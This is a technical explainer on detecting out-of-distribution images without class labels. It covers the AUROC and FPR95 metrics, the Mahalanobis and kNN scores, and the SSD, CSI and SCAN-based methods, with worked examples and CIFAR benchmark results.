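# Out-of-distribution detection from unlabelled training data: estimating class prototypes automatically

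## Detecting unfamiliar inputs without class labels: the task, the scores and the benchmarks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object gives one of those ten names to every picture, even a picture of something else, often with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the model and flags such pictures so that a person or a fallback procedure can handle them. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists medical diagnosis and autonomous driving as typical uses. A diagnostic system should not classify an unknown disease as a known one, and a driving system should hand control to a human in a scene unlike any in its training data.

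Data that the detector should accept are in-distribution (ID), and data it should reject are out-of-distribution (OOD). The distinction is nearly always based on class. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) write the quantity of interest as $P(y \notin Y_{in} \mid x)$, the probability that the true label $y$ of an input $x$ lies outside the set $Y_{in}$ of training labels. By this definition, a badly lit photograph of a cat is still ID for a model trained on cats, while a sharp photograph of an otter is OOD.

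Most strong detectors use class labels, one per training example, to learn where each class lies. A label-free detector has the same examples without the labels. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) defines both tasks. A detector trained with labels returns either one of the ID classes or "OOD", while a label-free detector returns only "ID" or "OOD". The label-free detector may still depend on its training data falling into classes, but it has to find those classes itself.

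### Neighbouring tasks, and why labels may be missing

One-class anomaly detection also trains on normal examples without labels, but those examples all belong to one category. The usual test treats one class of a dataset as normal and all its other classes as anomalies, and repeats the experiment for each class in turn. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) includes this test among others. A single centre may summarise one class well enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen, 2021) studies a setting that had received little attention, in which the normal data come from many classes and no example is labelled with its class.

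The unlabelled training data are clean, meaning that someone has already made sure every example is ID. This is a small amount of supervision, since it takes one judgement about the whole collection instead of a label for each image. Outlier detection, as Lu and colleagues use the term, lacks even this, because its data contain outliers from the start.

Zero-shot detection uses no ID training images. It relies on a large model pretrained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP, to compare a new picture with the names of the ID classes. It therefore needs those names, and they must mean the same thing in the captions as in the task. Yang and colleagues found that one such detector worked well on car models, which captions often name, but poorly on facial expressions, where pictures associated with "angry" included an angry fist.

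Labels are mostly missing because they cost money. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) starts from the observation that unlabelled ID data are easy to get in many applications, whereas fine-grained labels can be very expensive. A factory, for example, may hold a million photographs of defect-free parts that nobody has sorted by part number. Training without labels can also use much larger datasets than any team could annotate.

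### Scores, thresholds and two measures of accuracy

A detector computes an outlier score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold requires no OOD examples. Practitioners usually set it so that the detector accepts a fixed share of ID data, most often 95%.

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well the scores separate ID from OOD inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input; random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

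Suppose 20 ID inputs have the scores 1 to 20, and five OOD inputs have the scores 12.5, 18.5, 22, 25 and 30. The OOD input at 12.5 scores higher than 12 ID inputs, the one at 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other three score higher than all 20. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 90 of the 100 possible pairs of one OOD and one ID input, so the AUROC is 90%. To accept 95% of the ID inputs, the threshold must let through the lowest 19, so it lies at 19. Two of the five OOD inputs fall below it, so FPR95 is 40%. These scores look good on AUROC but mediocre on FPR95 because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 depends on the few ID inputs with the highest scores. FPR95 is closer to what a user would experience.

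The standard labelled baseline is maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced in 2016. A classifier ends in one number $a_c$ per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad \text{outlier score} = 1 - \max_c p_c .$$

One method treats an input as suspicious when a classifier gives no class a high softmax probability. It needs nothing beyond the classifier, so nearly every paper compares against it. Its weakness is that softmax probability measures how strongly the classifier favours one class over the others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that an abnormal input far from the decision boundary can therefore get a high probability. Without labels there is no such classifier,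 so a detector has to measure distance to the training data more directly.

### Embeddings and contrastive learning

Distance-based detectors compare embeddings rather than raw pixels, because shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels but not its content. An embedding is the vector, typically a few hundred numbers long, that a neural network computes for an input in one of its last layers. Ideally, images with similar content have nearby embeddings, and OOD images have embeddings far from those of all the training images.

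A labelled classifier acquires such embeddings as a by-product of learning its classes. Contrastive learning gets them without labels, and SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues published in 2020, is the version that most label-free detectors build on. The procedure takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, horizontal flipping, colour changes and conversion to grey. The network embeds all $2N$ copies, and a small additional network, the projection head, maps each embedding to a vector $u$ of length one. For copy $i$ with partner $j$, the loss is

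$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i^\top u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(u_i^\top u_k/\tau)},$$

where $u_i^\top u_j$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With two images there are four copies, so each copy has one partner and two strangers. Take $\tau = 0.5$. If the similarity is 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 to each stranger, the loss is about 0.34; if all three similarities are 0.1, it is 1.10. Training lowers the loss by pulling partners together and pushing all other images away.

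This formula doesn't refer to classes, and it pushes even two different photographs of frogs apart. Classes still tend to emerge, because similar images are hard to separate when the network has to ignore cropping and colour. Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR without labels on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They then used the labels to fit a linear classifier on the finished embeddings, and it reached 90.48% accuracy.

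However, the result depends on the alterations used. On the one-class version of CIFAR-10, the same group measured a mean AUROC of 87.9% for plain SimCLR, but 55.7%, close to guessing, after they removed cropping from the list of alterations. The person who chooses the alterations decides which differences between images the network should ignore, and so brings in some knowledge of the task even without class labels.

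### Distance to a centre, and why one centre is not enough

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a centre, scaled by how widely the data spread in each direction. Two units along a direction in which the data vary a great deal count for less than two units along one in which they hardly vary. Lee and colleagues brought it into OOD detection with labels. They computed the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the table of spreads and correlations, shared by all classes. As an outlier score their measure reads

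$$s(x) = \min_c \,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c),$$

with $z$ the embedding of $x$. In words, it is the squared, scaled distance to the nearest class. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against images of house numbers, this score in its plain form cut FPR95 from the 67.5% of the MSP baseline to 45.5%.

The scaling matters because plain Euclidean distance gives the most weight to the directions of the embedding space in which the ID data vary most. Sehwag and colleagues found that these directions were the worst at separating CIFAR-10, used as ID data, from the similar but more varied CIFAR-100, used as OOD data.

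Take away the labels and the class means $\mu_c$ are gone. The simplest substitute is one mean and one covariance for the entire training set, and a one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let half the training data come from a class centred at −3 and half from a class centred at +3, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0. The overall variance is the variance within the classes plus the squared distance of the class centres from the mean, $1 + 9 = 10$. In one dimension the squared Mahalanobis score is $(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, which gives:

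| Input | One centre at 0, variance 10 | Two prototypes at −3 and +3, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, $x = 0$ | 0 | 9 |
| True class centre, $x = 3$ | 0.9 | 0 |
| Distant point, $x = 10$ | 10 | 49 |

With one centre, the detector scores the midpoint between the classes as the most normal input, although almost no training examples lie there, and scores a perfect member of either class as less normal. A threshold that accepts 95% of the ID data accepts everything between about −4.6 and +4.6, including the gap between the classes. With two centres, the same rule accepts two separate intervals and rejects inputs between about −1.04 and +1.04. Both detectors easily catch the point at 10 in the last row. Class structure therefore makes no difference for inputs far from both classes, and a benchmark made of such inputs could not show a difference between the two detectors.

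A prototype is a vector that represents a group of similar training examples in embedding space, like the two centres in the table. The oldest way to find prototypes without labels is k-means clustering. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm starts with that many provisional centres. It assigns each example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. On the toy data, two centres would settle near −3 and +3, while three would probably split one class in half. Each example's cluster number can then replace the missing class label, as a pseudo-label. Sehwag and colleagues used the clusters directly in the Mahalanobis score, with a separate mean and covariance for each cluster.

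Other methods learn the prototypes while they train the network. In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) count prototype-based learning among the mainstream strategies for OOD detection, including methods that use labels. They observe that existing methods generally fix the number of prototypes; without labels, this number has to be guessed.

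### Distance to neighbours

The kNN score (for "k nearest neighbours") avoids prototypes altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every embedding to length one and take as outlier score the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest training example:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2 ,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the training embeddings. They used $k = 50$ on CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ on CIFAR-100. On the toy data above, with 2,000 training examples and $k = 50$, the score comes to about 1.04 at the midpoint and 0.06 at a class centre. It finds the gap without any notion of two classes, because hardly any examples lie there.

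The Mahalanobis score models each group as a Gaussian, but Sun and colleagues found that real embeddings failed a statistical test for that distribution. On the same network trained with CIFAR-10 labels, kNN had an FPR95 of 29.15% against 37.94% for Mahalanobis, averaged over five OOD datasets. However, Mahalanobis did better on three of the five datasets, two of them by a wide margin, and much worse on the other two, so these results don't show that either score is better in general. kNN also still needs good embeddings, because if the network places an unfamiliar class on top of a familiar one, the unfamiliar inputs have close neighbours and get low scores.

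### The datasets

The usual ID datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes: planes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower classes in 20 groups, which leaves only 500 training images per class and makes the class structure much harder to recover. Both come with labels, which experiments on label-free detection discard. The training data are therefore tidier than most unlabelled data, with classes of equal size and no images from outside those classes.

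For OOD data, researchers take test images from other collections at the same resolution. Sun and colleagues measured the MSP baseline on the five most common ones with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with labels:

| OOD dataset | Content | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street | 91.25 | 59.66 |
| LSUN | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 93.80 | 45.21 |
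| iSUN | Natural scenes | 92.12 | 54.57 |
| Textures | Close-up surfaces and patterns | 88.50 | 66.45 |
| Places365 | Photographs of places | 88.64 | 62.46 |

The classifier was 94% accurate on CIFAR-10. At the usual threshold, the baseline still accepted more than half of the out-of-distribution images on average, and its average AUROC was almost 91%.

A detector can score highly on such tests by picking up image-processing artefacts. Tack and colleagues noticed that a widely used version of LSUN, shrunk to CIFAR's size, contained artificial noise from faulty resizing, as did a resized set of ImageNet photographs. To show how easily this noise could be detected, they built a detector without a neural network. It sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and compares the total with the average for the training images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, this smoothness score reached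 an AUROC of 95.70% on the resized LSUN, more than many trained detectors. On a correctly resized version it fell to 44.13%, slightly worse than guessing.

Trained detectors also scored lower on the corrected images. One that learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated dropped from 89.2% to 77.7%. Anyone using older LSUN results therefore needs to check which version of the images they are based on. The LSUN-C images in the experiments of Sun and colleagues are a third version, made by cropping. The smoothness score also reached 85.88% on SVHN, where nobody has alleged a processing error. SVHN's house numbers are a different sort of picture from the training images, so a near-perfect result on SVHN is weak evidence that a detector has found the classes in its training data.

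Researchers classify OOD data by how similar they are to the ID data. Far OOD data differ in both content and style, as when a detector trained on handwritten digits is tested on CIFAR-10. Near OOD data resemble the ID data in both, and the standard example is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The smoothness score gets 52.14% on that pair, so pixel statistics don't help there. Near OOD data are much harder to detect even for strong detectors trained with labels. The best kNN variant of Sun and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10, had an average FPR95 of 11.07% on the five datasets in the table and 38.83% on CIFAR-100.

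Yang and colleagues added a harder level, adjacent OOD, in which the unfamiliar classes come from the same dataset as the familiar ones. They pick a quarter of the classes at random, withhold them from training and use them as the OOD data. In a dataset of facial expressions, for example, the same face may appear smiling in the ID data and frowning in the OOD data. The detector can no longer use differences in camera, lighting, background or style, so it has to rely on what its embeddings encode about the classes.

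## SSD and CSI: scoring inputs on self-supervised features

Until about 2020, most detectors trained on unlabelled photographs barely worked. A common design was the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, with the reconstruction error as the outlier score. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Sehwag and colleagues measured an autoencoder's AUROC at 51.3% against CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 50%, and at 2.5% against the house numbers of SVHN. The SVHN figure is so low because the autoencoder reconstructed house numbers better than new CIFAR-10 photographs, and so ranked nearly all of them as more normal.

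CSI ("contrasting shifted instances", 2020) and SSD (self-supervised outlier detection, 2021) did much better by scoring inputs on contrastive embeddings. Both are old for this field, and later papers mostly use them as baselines.

### How SSD works

SSD, the simpler of the two methods, first trains a network with the SimCLR loss. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger version of the ResNet-18, for 500 passes through the data at a temperature of 0.5. For detection, they removed the projection head and scaled the embedding from the layer before it to length one.

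Next, k-means divides the training embeddings into clusters. For each cluster $m$, SSD computes the mean $\mu_m$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_m$ of its members. A new input with embedding $z$ gets the outlier score

$$s(x) = \min_m \,(z - \mu_m)^\top \Sigma_m^{-1} (z - \mu_m),$$

the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. In the labelled score of Lee and colleagues all classes share one covariance matrix, whereas here each cluster has its own. A cluster can then be long in one direction and thin in another without affecting its neighbours, but there are many more numbers to estimate.

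SSD sets its threshold on ID images held back from training.

### Why one cluster worked best

Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of clusters, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, and tried embeddings from the end of each of a ResNet's four successive blocks. AUROC rose with the number of clusters in the first three blocks but fell in the last, which gave the best detection overall. They therefore used a single cluster from then on, so SSD's published results come from one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole training set.

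Later descriptions of SSD differ for this reason. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) presents the version with k-means clusters. Yang and colleagues describe SSD as the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of all the training data, which is the version that produced the published results.

The result is surprising after the one-dimensional example, where a single centre missed the gap between the two classes. Sehwag and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but the number of dimensions probably accounts for much of it. The centres of ten classes can differ from their common mean in at most nine directions, while a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048. If the classes all have the same covariance, a single centre and ten separate centres give identical scores in all the remaining directions.

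Suppose we add 99 directions to the one-dimensional example, where both classes have mean 0 and variance 1 in each new direction. Suppose also that the OOD inputs lie in the gap, at 0 in the original direction, but have a variance of 1.5 in the other 99. ID inputs score about 100 on average with either detector, while the OOD inputs average 148.5 with one centre and 157.5 with two. The single centre still misses the gap, but this only reduces the average difference between OOD and ID scores from about 57.5 to 48.5. Real embeddings seem to behave somewhat like this, since the directions of greatest variation did little to help separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

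That explains why clusters might add little, but not why they hurt. A plausible reason is estimation error. A covariance matrix for 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million distinct entries. With one cluster, all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images can be used to estimate them. With ten clusters, each matrix is estimated from about 5,000 images, and with a hundred, from about 500. The matrix cannot be inverted in the last case because there are fewer images than dimensions.

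Estimation error can't fully explain why a single cluster works best, however. When Sehwag and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with labels, using more clusters improved its Mahalanobis score. Such a classifier groups each class tightly and pushes the classes apart, so a single centre fits its embeddings badly, whereas SimCLR pushes apart even images of the same class. But a single cluster was also best when they added labels to the contrastive loss, which then pulls images of the same class together. Neither estimation error nor the tightness of the classes explains that result well.

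### SSD's results

Sehwag and colleagues compared SSD with a ResNet-50 that they trained on class labels for equally long and also scored by Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC in per cent:

| ID data | OOD data | SSD, no labels | Labelled network, Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 97.6 | 97.8 |
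| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 96.5 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 95.2 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.9 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 79.5 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 79.6 | 62.6 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, SSD did almost as well without labels as with them. With CIFAR-100, it scored higher than the labelled network on four of the five OOD datasets, but this overstates its advantage because the Mahalanobis score worked badly on that network. Labels helped on the near-OOD pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the MSP baseline on the same labelled network reached 78.0% and SSD reached 69.6%. Against SVHN, SSD did better, with 94.9% to MSP's 78.9%.

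SSD performed poorly on that pair, as measured by FPR95. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it wrongly accepted 89.4% of CIFAR-10 images, not much better than guessing. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it wrongly accepted 50.7% of CIFAR-100 images.

Sehwag and colleagues also built a labelled version, SSD+, in which the contrastive loss treats images of the same class as positive pairs. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 90.6% to 93.4%. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it rose to only 72.1% with the Mahalanobis score. It reached 78.3% when they instead trained a small classifier on the embeddings and used its softmax probabilities as the score, so much of the benefit of labels on this pair came from a score that used the classes.

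Two other experiments suggest that SSD depends mostly on the quality of its embeddings. In the first, Sehwag and colleagues varied the temperature of the contrastive loss for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. As the temperature rose from 0.001 to 0.5, classification accuracy rose from 70.8% to 90.5% and AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 66.7% to 89.5%. In the second, they used STL-10, a dataset with nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10 but larger images. Adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the 5,000 training images raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.7% to 99.4%. This pair may be easier to separate than it sounds, because the CIFAR-100 images had to be enlarged from 32 to 96 pixels, which blurs them. Still, a label-free method can use extra data of this kind without annotation.

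Labels can also be too coarse to help. When the same group merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five or two, existing detectors that train on labels became much worse at recognising CIFAR-100 images as out-of-distribution. SSD was unaffected because it does not use class labels.

### CSI: rotated copies as stand-ins for unfamiliar images

SSD uses standard contrastive training. Tack and colleagues changed the training by using alterations that SimCLR normally avoids, mainly rotation. When they trained the network to ignore rotation along with the other alterations, SimCLR's mean AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% to 76.5%. When they instead trained it to treat a rotated image as a different image, the AUROC rose to 94.3%.

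CSI makes four versions of every training image, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It treats each version as a separate image with two altered copies of its own, so the contrastive loss pushes the four versions apart. An upside-down horse, for example, serves as an artificial OOD example, close to the training data but not part of it. The network also learns to predict each image's rotation through a second loss with equal weight. On one-class CIFAR-10, the contrastive loss alone gave 91.6%, the prediction loss alone gave 88.6%, and the two together gave 94.3%.

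Tack and colleagues propose a way to choose the alteration without OOD data. They train plain SimCLR, apply each candidate alteration to ID images and measure how easily the detector tells the altered images from the originals. Rotation was the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 85.2%, followed by cutting the image into tiles and shuffling them, with 83.8%. These two also worked best in CSI. The best alteration depends on the data, because a rotated texture is still an ordinary texture. With textures as ID data and textile images as OOD data, rotation made detection worse than it was with plain SimCLR, while added noise improved it.

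### The CSI score

Unlike SSD, CSI fits no centre or covariance. Its basic score compares an input with the single most similar training image:

$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \cos\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big)\cdot \lVert z(x)\rVert .$$

Here $z$ is the output of the projection head before scaling to length one, and $x_m$ runs over the training images. High values indicate ID inputs, the opposite of an outlier score.

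The first factor is similar to the kNN score with $k=1$. The second, the length of the vector, is harder to justify, since the contrastive loss uses only directions. Tack and colleagues found that ID images still end up with longer vectors than OOD images, and suspect that increasing length is an easy way for training to make two copies of an image more similar. Suppose the vectors of two copies end half a unit to either side of a common direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.6 if they extend one unit along that direction, and about 0.95 if they extend three. Training can therefore lower the loss by lengthening the vectors of the training images.

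On one-class CIFAR-10, length alone detected outliers better (92.70%) than similarity to the nearest training image (90.12%), and the product of the two reached 93.32%. Computing length requires no comparison with stored images or classes.

The full detector combines several scores. It rotates the input to each of the four angles, compares each version with training images at the same angle, and sums the results. It also adds the network's evidence for the correct rotation at each angle, because a network should recognise the orientation of familiar objects more readily. It averages the total over copies of the input with random crops and colour changes. The AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 was 92.22% with 4 copies per test image, 94.13% with 40, and 94.31% when the crops were also restricted to a typical size.

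This makes CSI computationally intensive. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSI needs four times as much computation in both training and testing, implicitly compared with the paper's own detector, PALM. In the paper's experiments on unlabelled CIFAR-100, CSI outperformed SSD on average.

Tack and colleagues found that they did not need to store all the training images. They ran k-means on the embeddings and kept only the cluster centres. With 1% as many centres as images, the one-class AUROC was still 94.22%. For a CIFAR-10 class, that means 50 centres instead of 5,000 images at each rotation. The centres are effectively prototypes, although their purpose here is to save memory rather than to recover classes.

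### CSI's results, and the role of class structure

Tack and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 without labels. They compared it with a labelled version of CSI, which uses softmax probabilities averaged over the rotations, and with an ordinary classifier scored by MSP. The AUROC in per cent was:

| OOD data | CSI, no labels | CSI with labels | Ordinary classifier, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
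| SVHN | 99.8 | 97.9 | 88.6 |
| LSUN, correctly resized | 90.3 | 93.5 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, correctly resized | 93.3 | 94.0 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.2 | 92.2 | 85.8 |
| Blends of two CIFAR-10 images | 79.3 | 80.1 | 75.4 |

CSI without labels beat the ordinary classifier in every row. Labels improved CSI by three points on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on the blends, which were the hardest test for all three detectors. The paper uses CIFAR-100 as unlabelled ID data only in one-class form, with one of its 20 groups as normal at a time. CSI averaged 89.6% in those tests.

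On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SSD scored 90.6% and CSI 89.2%, but SSD used a larger network. With a ResNet-18, SSD scored 89.5%, about the same as CSI, even though SSD measures distance to a single centre and CSI measures similarity to individual images. For this pair of datasets, then, a score can work without explicit classes if the embeddings are good.

The embeddings have some class structure. When Tack and colleagues plotted SimCLR embeddings of CIFAR-10 in two dimensions, images of the same class lay together. But detection depends on more than how well the embeddings separate the classes. CSI's rotations greatly improved one-class detection without improving classification, since a linear classifier reached 90.19% accuracy on CSI's embeddings, no better than on those of plain SimCLR. CSI also clearly outperformed SSD on the same one-class test, by 94.3% to 90.0%.

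CIFAR-10 is a favourable case because its ten classes look quite different from one another. SSD's 69.6% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is much less encouraging. When Yang and colleagues withheld classes from datasets of faces and cars, SSD did little better than guessing.

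## Clustering images into pseudo-classes before training the detector

SSD uses clusters only to compute distances, and it works best with a single cluster. Cohen and colleagues use clusters as training targets. They cluster the unlabelled images, give each image its cluster number as a pseudo-label, and train a network to classify the images by pseudo-label. They then compute the kNN score, with $k=1$, on that network's embeddings.

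Training on pseudo-labels should help only if the clusters resemble real classes. Cohen and colleagues therefore replaced k-means with SCAN, an algorithm designed to recover the classes in a set of images.

### How SCAN forms clusters

In *SCAN*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020) start from a weakness of k-means. When they applied it to SimCLR embeddings of CIFAR-10, the clusters differed in size and were only 65.9% accurate on average, with large differences between runs. To measure accuracy, they pair each cluster with a different class so that as many images as possible fall in the cluster paired with their own class. Accuracy is the share of images that do. They use labels only for this measurement.

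SCAN (semantic clustering by adopting nearest neighbors) has three steps. It first trains a ResNet-18 with SimCLR and lists each image's 20 nearest neighbours in embedding space. Most of these neighbours belong to the same class as the image.

The clustering step adds a softmax output with one probability per cluster. For an image $x$, let $p(x)$ be the vector of these probabilities, $N(x)$ the set of neighbours, and $\bar p_c$ the average probability of cluster $c$ over the whole dataset $D$. Training minimises

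$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\,\sum_{x' \in N(x)} \log\big(p(x)^\top p(x')\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c .$$

The double sum is a consistency constraint that favours putting an image and its neighbours confidently in the same cluster. Suppose there are two clusters and an image has the probabilities (0.9, 0.1). A neighbour with the same probabilities adds 0.20 to the loss, while a neighbour with (0.1, 0.9) adds 1.71. If both have (0.5, 0.5), they agree but still add 0.69, so training also discourages uncertain assignments.

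On its own, this constraint allows a useless solution in which every image is in one cluster and the double sum is zero. The term with $\lambda$ prevents this by favouring clusters of equal size. Van Gansbeke and colleagues set $\lambda = 5$, so with ten clusters the term is 0 if all images share one cluster and about −11.5 if the clusters are equally full. The preference for equal clusters suits CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size, but it does not suit every dataset.

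Using five neighbours per image raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 79.3%, from 56.3% when the group required agreement only between altered copies of the same image.

Some neighbours belong to other classes, and the last step, self-labelling, corrects some of the resulting errors. SCAN selects the images whose most probable cluster has a probability above 0.99 and uses that cluster as their label. It then trains the network on strongly altered copies of these images. As the network's predicted probabilities rise, more images pass the threshold. Self-labelling raised average accuracy from 81.8% to 87.6%, and the best of ten runs reached 88.3%, the figure that Cohen and colleagues quote. The same network trained with true labels reached 93.8%.

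Self-labelling depends on strong image augmentations. When Van Gansbeke and colleagues used SimCLR's milder augmentations throughout, accuracy fell to 10%, which is what random guessing would give with ten classes.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained network on the clusters

SCAN's network can already serve as a detector. Cohen and colleagues used its embeddings to score each input by the distance to the nearest training image. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROC was 90.2%, slightly better than CSI's 89.2%. With SVHN as OOD data, it was 94.3%, well below CSI's 99.8%.

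Their full method transfers the clusters to a stronger network, a ResNet-152, which is a much deeper relative of the ResNet-18. It was pretrained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in a thousand classes. They fine-tuned it for five passes through the CIFAR-10 images, with a small learning rate and the SCAN clusters as labels. The method therefore needs no labels for the ID data, but its pretraining used ImageNet's labels.

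Fine-tuning makes the network better at separating the clusters, but it can erase useful knowledge from pretraining, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so detection accuracy goes up and down during training. The AUROC was 86.5% before fine-tuning and 92.9%, 88.9%, 92.9%, 92.6% and 92.3% after each of the five passes. Choosing the best pass would require OOD examples, which the method isn't supposed to have. Cohen and colleagues instead averaged the network's weights over the five passes, and the averaged network reached 93.3%, better than any single pass.

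In a different dataset with larger images, the training images closest to an OOD photograph in the original embedding space came from several ID classes that each shared some attribute with the photograph. After fine-tuning, the closest images tended to come from a single class and to be less similar to the photograph, which makes the photograph easier to flag.

### Why wrong cluster labels distort the Mahalanobis distance

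If the detector used a Mahalanobis score for each cluster, every image in the wrong cluster would affect that cluster's mean and covariance.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, two equally large classes are centred at −3 and +3, each with a variance of 1. If clustering puts 10% of each class in the wrong cluster, the cluster means move inwards to −2.4 and +2.4. The variance of each cluster rises to $1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 6^2 = 4.24$, because 10% of its members now come from the class centred six units away. At the midpoint between the classes, the squared Mahalanobis score falls from 9 to $2.4^2/4.24 \approx 1.36$. At the 95% threshold, the region around the midpoint that the detector rejects shrinks from about ±1.04 to about ±0.14.

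The kNN score doesn't change in this example because it ignores the labels. In the full method, wrong labels still affect it indirectly, because the network learns its embeddings from them. Wrong labels affect the Mahalanobis score through the embeddings too, and also by distorting the means and covariances.

Cohen and colleagues chose kNN with $k=1$ for this reason. Their experiments only partly support the choice, because the best score differed between dataset pairs.

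### Results, and how much the clusters contribute

The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Cohen and colleagues used one pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

| Pretrained network | Labels for fine-tuning | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None, not fine-tuned | 83.3 |
| ResNet-18 | SCAN clusters | 90.8 |
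| ResNet-152 | None, not fine-tuned | 86.5 |
| ResNet-152 | k-means clusters | 87.3 |
| ResNet-152 | SCAN clusters | 93.3 |
| ViT | SCAN clusters | 96.7 |

The quality of the clusters matters. On the same ResNet-152, SCAN clusters added 6.8 points and k-means clusters only 0.8, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement. Adaptation to CIFAR-10 in general doesn't explain it either, because a contrastive method that adapts the same network without clusters reached 90.0%.

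The choice of network also matters, since most of the advantage over plain SCAN on this pair of datasets came from the larger networks. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 scored 90.8%, barely more than the 90.2% of SCAN's own embeddings, which need no pretraining on other data. Fine-tuning the ResNet-18 helped more against SVHN, where it scored 98.6% and SCAN scored 94.3%.

With the ViT, the method scored only 1.7 points below a similar method by Stanislav Fort and colleagues, which was trained on the true CIFAR-10 classes and reached 98.4%. That gap is small, considering that SCAN put about 12% of images in the wrong cluster. The labels may not account for the whole gap, because Fort and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance instead of kNN.

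Detection worked better with two separate stages. When Cohen and colleagues ran SCAN directly on the pretrained ResNet-152 and used the resulting embeddings for detection, AUROC was 87.3% after the SimCLR step, 83.4% after clustering and 89.3% after self-labelling, compared with 93.3% for the two-stage method. They attribute the lower scores to forgetting, in which the network's embeddings drift away from what it learned in pretraining as it searches for clusters. In the two-stage method, a separate network finds the clusters and the pretrained network only learns them.

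The drop to 83.4%, below the original network's score, fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate forgetting as the cause. SCAN's standard settings include 300 passes through the data after SimCLR, compared with five passes of fine-tuning, so the single-stage network trained for much longer as well as on a different loss. Starting from a pretrained network improved cluster accuracy only slightly.

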